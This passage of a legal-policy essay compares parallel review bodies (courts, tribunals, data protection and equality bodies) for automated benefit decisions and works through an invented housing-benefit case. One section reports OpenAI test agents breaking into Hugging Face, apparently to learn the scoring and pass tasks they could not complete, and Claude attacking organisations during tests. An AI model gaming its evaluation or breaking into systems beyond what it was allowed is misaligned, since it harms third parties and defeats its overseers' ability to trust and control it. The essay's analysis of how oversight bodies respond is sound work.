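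The duty to consult comes from sincere cooperation, a general principle of EU law, so it plausibly extends beyond competition cases. A market surveillance authority examining the city's fraud score would be wise to consult the data protection authority before concluding that the payroll data were unlawful. The AI Act also requires supervisors to keep each other informed, which supports this reading. Unlike C-132/21, *Meta* ranks two bodies by subject, at least on questions of data protection. However, it binds authorities and does not require a civil court to follow a regulator.

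A company that loses before two authorities may face two fines. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, whether the first case ended in acquittal or conviction. When bpost challenged its second fine on this ground, the CJEU held in March 2022 (C-117/20) that the test is whether the facts are identical, even if the authorities apply different laws.

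Two authorities may still punish the same conduct if they pursue different legitimate aims and clear rules let the company foresee that both could act. They must also coordinate their proceedings, conduct them close together in time, and keep the combined penalties proportionate to the seriousness of the offence. The competition authority helped to meet the last condition by taking the postal regulator's fine into account when it set its own. If these conditions are met, the supplier of a fraud score could receive one fine for misusing personal data and another for breaching the AI Act. The rule against double punishment would not stop a tribunal from restoring the woman's benefit or a court from awarding her compensation, because neither is a punishment.

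Other arrangements avoid a formal conflict. Under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, a US court can pause a case so that an expert agency can decide the question first. A dispute settlement body's rulings do not bind platforms, so a platform can ignore a ruling it disagrees with.

### Whether parallel routes protect people

Fritz and Duschnig call having two routes part of how the EU protects people's rights, "not a flaw in the system". The Hungarian case supports this view. If BE had been able to go only to the authority, he would have got nothing unless a court later overturned the refusal. For the Austrian doctor, the complaint was a fallback in case her lawsuit failed on a technicality.

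The two routes also lead to different remedies, as they did for the Uber drivers, so someone who wants compensation and a change in the system has good reason to use both.

One argument against a second review body is that it can also be wrong. If a person can overturn a decision by winning before either body, adding a second one corrects more wrong decisions but also reverses more correct ones. The benefit is smaller if both bodies rely on the same documents.

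Parallel cases are also expensive. McCann FitzGerald, a law firm that advises companies, expects the 2026 ruling to disappoint organisations, which may have to defend themselves before both a court and an authority over the same alleged breach. Claimants face extra expense too, and a large company can pay for two sets of lawyers more easily than the woman in the example can. An authority that repeats a court's work also has less time for people who cannot afford to sue.

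The most awkward point for defenders of parallel routes is the Court of Justice's concession that conflicting rulings weaken people's protection. If one body rules that a company broke the law and another rules that it did not, someone who won before the first may face more litigation, and others in the same position cannot rely on the victory.

Having two review routes seems to be a safeguard, but also a defect if the two bodies contradict each other and the law has no way to resolve the conflict. Closing one route, as Austria did, prevents the contradiction but leaves people without an alternative when the remaining route fails. Letting the authority wait for the other body's ruling is better, provided the complaint stays open and the wait has a limit. An authority that departs from a final judgment should at least have to explain why.

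### One break-in and several investigations

A current case, though not about a benefit claim, shows how little law there is for disagreements that cross borders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not intend this. By early December, an outside evaluator had reported on the break-in, California had sued over it, and the European Commission was reportedly preparing a formal investigation.

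| Body | Main question | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| METR, an independent evaluator of AI models | What did the agents do, and why? | Nothing |
| San Francisco Superior Court | Did OpenAI endanger and mislead the public? | Court orders and financial penalties |
| European Commission | Did OpenAI meet its duties under the AI Act? | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 agents took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could get a passing grade on tasks they could not complete. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions.

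OpenAI set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR say nothing important to their conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit they worried while drafting that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some of their choices, though they stand by their findings.

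California sued OpenAI on 16 November after the Hugging Face hack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or supervision. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI responds that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

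In October, the European Commission requested information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission will publicly confirm only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

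METR's findings and California's allegations could both be true. METR asked mainly what the agents did in one week of July, while California asks whether the company should have prevented it. An agent's motive does not settle whether its developer was careless. METR also cannot settle when OpenAI should have noticed the attack, because the review's scope ended on 13 July and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week later. OpenAI's own report is more relevant to that question. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's concession that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. California will presumably treat this as an admission, while OpenAI can answer that such signals are easier to recognise afterwards.

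The California court and the Commission may both have to judge whether OpenAI took adequate precautions, and they could disagree. The court could find that the break-in was foreseeable and the safeguards were inadequate, while the Commission could accept that OpenAI had assessed the risk properly. The two conclusions might still be compatible because the legal standards differ, but they would give a company little guidance on how to run its next test.

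The Commission might also never reach that question. The AI Act exempts research, but the people who told Bloomberg about the planned investigation think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. If the exemption applies, the Commission could close the case without clearing OpenAI of carelessness. OpenAI would probably still cite the closure in California.

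Incompatible orders are less likely but conceivable. A California judge might stop OpenAI from testing certain models until it can contain them better. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, so the Commission might demand tests that the judge had halted. OpenAI could perhaps satisfy both by building a safer test environment or delaying a release, if the two bodies agreed on a timetable.

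No rule ranks these bodies, and METR's report is not binding. The duty to consult in *Meta* applies only to authorities within the EU, and the Charter's ban on double punishment would not require the Commission to reduce a fine to account for a penalty already imposed by a Californian court. The court may consider a Commission decision as evidence, and the Commission may consider the court's judgment, but neither has to wait for the other or explain why its findings differ.

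Disagreement is possible within the United States too. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information. If more states sue, each state's courts will apply their own law. In a separate dispute, eight states have already filed coordinated lawsuits in their own courts, all on 14 October and all with the core allegation that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of ChatGPT, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

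Agreement among all these bodies about the break-in would be weaker evidence than it looks, because much of what outsiders know about the agents comes from records that OpenAI selected and supplied. California complains that the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court and a regulator that both rely on METR's report would both miss anything left out of the records OpenAI supplied, so California's demand for the full list of incidents matters to the Commission as well.

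## A complete review protocol, worked through one case

No rule determines which of the bodies investigating the Hugging Face break-in has final authority. Such a rule would be easier to write for a case about a stopped housing benefit, because one parliament can legislate for nearly all the review bodies. The ten steps below illustrate what that rule might contain. Some exist separately, but no country has adopted them all as a set. The deadlines are guesses about what well-staffed bodies could manage.

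1. The city writes to the claimant at least 14 days before it stops a payment. It discloses that a program scored the claim, names the facts that mattered most and explains how to object.
2. The claimant can object at a single office, by phone, in person or online. The date of that contact counts as the date of complaint for every review body.
3. Within three working days, a clerk at the office divides the objection into questions and sends each one to the body responsible for it. The clerk cannot reject an objection, and the claimant can still approach any body directly.
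4. All the bodies work from one record, but each sees only the parts it needs.
5. The city has ten working days to reconsider. If it confirms its decision or misses the deadline, the case moves to the tribunal without a new appeal, and the tribunal has six weeks to rule. Other bodies have 90 days to decide or to explain a delay.
6. Payments continue or resume during the review, unless a tribunal judge finds evidence of fraud beyond the program's score.
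7. If the tribunal corrects the same kind of mistake three times in 90 days, its registrar refers the pattern to the city and the regulators. The city then has 30 days to find other people affected.
8. A body that needs an answer on another body's subject must ask for it, and waits up to 30 days.
9. Each question belongs to one body, whose answer stands unless a court overrules it.
10. The bodies publish their rulings without names, and the city publishes its response.

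The ninth step needs a list that everyone can consult.

| Question | Who decides | What the city must do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claimant qualify? | Tribunal | Obey the ruling |
| Did the city use her data lawfully? | Data protection authority | Obey any order |
| Does the program discriminate? | Equality body | Follow the finding, or publish a legal reason for refusing |
| Does the contract continue? | The city | Decide, within the terms of the contract |

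### Steps that a claimant can enforce

A government could publish this protocol and change very little. Gaikwad and colleagues would test such a document with four questions: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. An algorithm register might cover the first two. The protocol covers all four, but each promise needs a later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause to enforce it. The claimant's rights to notice and to continued payment would need a statute, the shared record would need a clause in the supplier's contract, and the clerk's salary would need a budget line. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm US agencies' implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

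Notice is a good candidate for a statute because governments can easily withdraw weaker promises. A 2024 US federal memorandum introduced notice and a chance to opt out. Its April 2025 replacement kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight but dropped both notice and the opt-out.

Without notice, the other nine steps may never begin. Pi and Proctor report that Pittsburgh started using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017 and that the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a research paper. They also want researchers to judge explanations by whether people can use them to spot errors and challenge decisions, rather than by whether people say they understand or trust them. A city could test its letters this way by giving volunteers a made-up claim and a letter containing one wrong fact, then counting how many find the error.

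The single office should have a phone line and a counter, because Pi and Proctor report that people who are older, less educated or do not use computers may be especially reluctant to go to court. An ombudsman could run it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed an "AI ombudsman" who would help people with complaints, direct them to the right regulator and tell the government which harms keep occurring. Pi and Proctor say that existing ombudsmen could hire AI experts, or a new specialist could work alongside them. For housing benefit, the existing ombudsman seems the better choice, since most callers will need someone who knows the benefit rules, and many will not know that a program was involved.

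### The record that travels with a case

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a decision process reviewable if the people who run it keep the records that others need to assess it, from the decision to buy a system through to any later investigation. They borrow the idea from legality review in the English courts. A reviewer can often check a computer-assisted decision in the same way, without understanding how the model works internally. It may be enough to know which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, what information it received about this claimant, and what the official did with the result.

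*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* divides the process into four stages. In the protocol, each stage would add to a file on the program, and the later stages would also add to a file on the claimant.

| Stage | File on the program | File on the woman's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, impact assessment, contract | Nothing |
| Model building | Data sources, choice of factors, test results | Nothing |
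| Decision-making | Versions, monitoring, how often officials overrule the score | Her score, the version used, the dated payroll record, what the official did |
| Investigation | Audits, referred patterns, repairs | Her objection, the replies, the rulings, any repayment |

The file on the program closely resembles the "Model and System Dossier" that *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would add to the official record of any US agency decision that relies on AI. The dossier would contain the tests, monitoring and change log that would earn an agency deference in court, as well as separate results for different groups of people and the names of the officials responsible. If the supplier withheld something as a trade secret, the agency would have to explain what was missing and why. A program that sorts the mail would need far less paperwork than one that recommends refusing disability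 benefits.

Cobbe and colleagues say such records should be relevant to the body that will use them, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who read them. They should also cover what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the manual. If the city instructs officials to compare each score with the claimant's form, the log should show whether the official opened the form.

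Recording everything would be a mistake, because reviewers would struggle to find what mattered and a large store of private information could attract police interest or cause serious harm if it leaked. The equality body in the protocol would therefore receive grouped figures without names, and the system would log everyone who opened a file.

An error in a shared record can also mislead every review body that relies on it, so the tribunal should have to obtain at least one piece of evidence itself, such as a letter from the former employer.

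### When an update needs a new process

A dossier is out of date as soon as the supplier changes the program, but requiring a full legal process for every small adjustment would make updates nearly impossible. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would therefore have the agency decide whether an update is material by considering whether it changes how many people are refused, which factors drive the results, how different groups fare, or the basic design of the model. A change in the driving factors matters even if the refusal rate stays the same. When a program that used to rely on work history starts to rely on medical evidence, claimants need to know so they can send in different documents.

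After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. These steps are less demanding than the public consultation that a new US regulation normally requires, though an update that in effect rewrites the rule would need the ordinary process for amending it. The agency should set its thresholds for a material change in advance, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a large change was small. It could also run the same set of past claims through the old and new versions and compare the results.

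This could add another layer of paperwork to governments that already have too much. The article cites a recent US revision of the limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction to change one number. It argues that with reusable, partly automated audits, the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. It concedes that the proposal fails if this is false, and nobody has yet tried it on a large enough scale to find out.

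### How the bodies would coordinate

Freeman and Rossi sort the ways US agencies work together by how binding they are. Duties to consult vary the most. Under the pesticide laws, the environmental regulator "may consult" other agencies about an application, which it could probably do anyway. When it writes pesticide regulations, it must ask the agriculture and health departments for their views and publish any prompt comments with its reply. Energy regulators who license a dam must adopt other agencies' recommendations unless these conflict with the law. The strictest duty applies to the Interior Department, which cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste until the environmental regulator agrees.

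The protocol treats the equality body's findings like the recommendations on dams. With a weaker duty, the city could acknowledge the findings and continue unchanged. A veto would protect claimants better when the equality body is right, but it would let one body block a program indefinitely, and bargaining over vetoes can be slow and expensive.

Agencies can also sign agreements about who does what. These are quick to make, but courts generally cannot enforce them and agencies often neglect them. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and companies still had to go from one agency to the next. A second agreement, in 2009, set out which agency would lead on each type of project, fixed deadlines and required a single record. Freeman and Rossi wrote too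 soon afterwards to say how well it worked.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies operate, turned much of this research into advice. Its *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012) recommends written policies for settling disputes over jurisdiction. It also suggests that agreements include measures of progress and an expiry date, and that agencies publish those that affect the public's rights. The city and the review bodies could sign a two-year agreement along these lines covering forms, deadlines and access to the record, but an independent tribunal could not promise how it would rule.

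Joint rules are more binding because agencies must go through a formal process to change them. US agencies issued 139 joint rules in 2010, or 3.9% of all their rules. Staff from two agencies met regularly, often daily, and shared their data to write joint standards for car emissions and fuel economy, though each agency kept its own computer model. A data protection authority and an equality body could write one rule on how cities must test fraud programs, so that suppliers would not have to follow two sets of instructions.

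The evidence on costs is thin. Freeman and Rossi argue that agencies use more staff time at the start and save more later by avoiding duplicated work and lawsuits. This is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than measured savings, and they propose that the government start tracking what coordination costs. ACUS recommended beginning with the most prominent joint projects. Advice that arrives after an agency has decided is mostly wasted, so the city should consult the equality body before it buys a fraud program, when changing the design is still cheap.

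### The housing benefit case, from May to November 2027

The events and figures in this case are invented. About 10,000 people in the city receive housing benefit. On 10 May 2027 the software company installs a new version of the fraud program and describes it as a routine update. The new version gives more weight to conflicts between a claimant's form and the payroll database. The number of people who lose their payments over such conflicts rises from about 20 a month to about 60.

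The protocol could have worked at this point without anyone having to complain. The city had decided that a 25% rise counted as a material change, but it had not told anyone to check the figure.

The woman left her cleaning job on 31 March and told the city on 6 April, but her employer never reported her departure to the payroll database. On 14 June the program flags the conflict, and an official confirms the stop within a minute. In its letter of 15 June, the city correctly gives the payroll record as the main reason. She assumes her April form has settled the matter and puts the letter aside, but her €800 does not arrive on 1 July.

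She phones the single office on 5 July and mentions that two former colleagues have received the same letter. By 8 July the clerk has asked the city whether she qualifies, and has sent the question about her data to the data protection authority and the one about her colleagues to the equality body. A hurried clerk might have written down only "payment missing", and the equality body would not have learned about the colleagues.

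The city asks the tribunal not to restart her payments during the review, arguing that a high fraud score is itself evidence of fraud. On 14 July a judge rejects this, because the score rests on the payroll record and the city has no other evidence. The city pays on 16 July, two weeks after her rent was due. The exception for suspected fraud is a weak point in the protocol, because everyone a fraud program flags is suspected of fraud, and a less careful judge could apply the exception to all of them.

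On 19 July the city's internal reviewer reads the same payroll record and upholds the decision to stop the claimant's benefit. The case moves to the tribunal automatically, so she does not have to file another appeal. The tribunal writes to her former employer, who confirms that she left in March. On 24 August, 50 days after her call, the tribunal rules that she qualifies and restores her benefit permanently. The ruling binds the city only in her case.

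This is the tribunal's third such ruling since June, so the registrar refers the pattern on 26 August. By 24 September the city has found 240 people who lost payments over a payroll conflict since the update. A less honest city could have searched only among people who had already complained. The city contacts the 240 people's employers, learns that 84 of them had left the job, and repays all 84.

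On 1 October the data protection authority finds that the city used the woman's data lawfully. National law allows cities to compare claims with payroll records and to score them automatically, as long as claimants can get a human review, and the city corrected her record after the tribunal's ruling. Another authority might have been stricter about accuracy, since she had told the city the truth in April. She can challenge the finding in court.

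The equality body takes longer because it needs the results of the city's search. The city does not record ethnicity, so the equality body gets the data protection authority's permission to use country of birth as a rough substitute. About 3,000 of the claimants were born abroad, and 48 of them (1.6%) wrongly lost payments, compared with 36 (0.5%) of the other 7,000. The likely reason is that cleaning firms and temporary employment agencies, where many immigrants work, are slow to report departures.

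On 29 October the equality body finds indirect discrimination, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Preventing fraud is a good reason to check payroll records, but the city could have phoned employers before stopping anyone's rent money. This finding does not contradict the data protection authority, since the city may be allowed to use the records and still discriminate in how it uses them.

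The city has given itself until 19 November to decide about the contract. None of the three findings orders it to suspend the program. The tribunal's ruling concerns one claimant, and the data protection authority found only that the city may use the data. The equality body requires the city to provide a remedy or publish a legal reason for refusing one, but lets the city choose the remedy.

Suspending the whole contract would stop the discrimination at once, but the city would also miss the roughly 39 people a month whom the program correctly flagged as still having a job. Phoning the employer before each of the 60 monthly stops would take perhaps 30 hours of staff time and prevent most of the wrong ones. The better decision is therefore to suspend the May version, go back to the earlier one, and forbid officials to stop a payment until they have checked with the employer. Because the earlier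 version used the same payroll records, the city should also publish that version's error rates by country of birth every three months. If the rates do not improve, the city should suspend the rest of the contract.

The city can do this only if its contract lets it return to an older version. Otherwise it can ignore the scores but may have to keep paying for them. A city that wanted to change nothing could publish a weak legal justification, and the equality body or a claimant would then have to sue.

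Under the EU AI Act, a significant redesign after 2 December 2027 could end the program's grace period, which otherwise lasts until August 2030. The supplier therefore has a reason to offer a small patch instead of a thorough repair.

The case also leaves some losses uncorrected. Pi and Proctor list the remedies that international law recognises for human rights violations: restoring what a person lost, compensation, rehabilitation, an apology or other acknowledgement, and a guarantee that the harm will not recur. The 84 people get their payments back, and the new checks offer some protection against a repeat. But anyone whose landlord evicted them in August would still have to sue for compensation, probably alone. Pi and Proctor recommend collective lawsuits. An EU directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, but it probably does not cover a dispute with a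 city over a public benefit.

### A single AI tribunal or a coordinated network

Nearly three months passed between the tribunal's ruling and the city's decision. At 21 wrong stops a month, about 60 people would have lost payments in that time. A single AI tribunal with powers over both claims and software could have restored the woman's benefit and, on the same day, ordered the city to stop relying on payroll conflicts. She would not have depended on a clerk to sort her complaint correctly. A single body could also employ a team of technical experts that no local tribunal could afford, and companies could not turn to a sympathetic regulator for help against a tougher one. Freeman and Rossi mention reports that banks did this during the 2008 financial crisis.

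The case for a network starts with the woman's dispute, which was about whether she had a job, a question ordinary benefits tribunals decide all the time. An AI tribunal would first have had to establish that a computer had made the decision, and the city would have had a reason to contest this by pointing to the official who confirmed the stop. If a clerk had made the same mistake from the same payroll record, the woman would have had to go to a different body. The discrimination also came to light because a specialist discrimination body examined the figures after the data protection authority had found nothing unlawful. If the two had been merged, their head might have settled that disagreement in private.

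A merger might not end disputes over jurisdiction either. The US Department of Homeland Security combined more than forty agencies, and Freeman and Rossi report that arguments over who investigates drug trafficking continued. Federal auditors warned that these disputes could lead to duplicated investigations and endanger officers.

A network can have the main advantage of a single body if a tribunal judge can pause a faulty practice when the registrar refers a repeated error. Pausing the practice until the city had completed its search would have prevented most of the 60 further mistakes. A network also needs an arbiter for disputes, and Freeman and Rossi accept that agencies in serious conflict will not coordinate without a central authority. Where tribunals and data protection authorities are independent, the arbiter should decide only who answers a question and by when.

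The network seems the better choice for people contesting decisions about benefits, but a single national team seems better for checking whether the software works. If forty cities buy the same fraud program, forty separate inspections would waste money, and most would be poor. The national team could test each new version and share the results with every tribunal and regulator. The equality body should still run its own tests for discrimination, because otherwise, if the national team missed a fault, every tribunal and regulator would miss it too.
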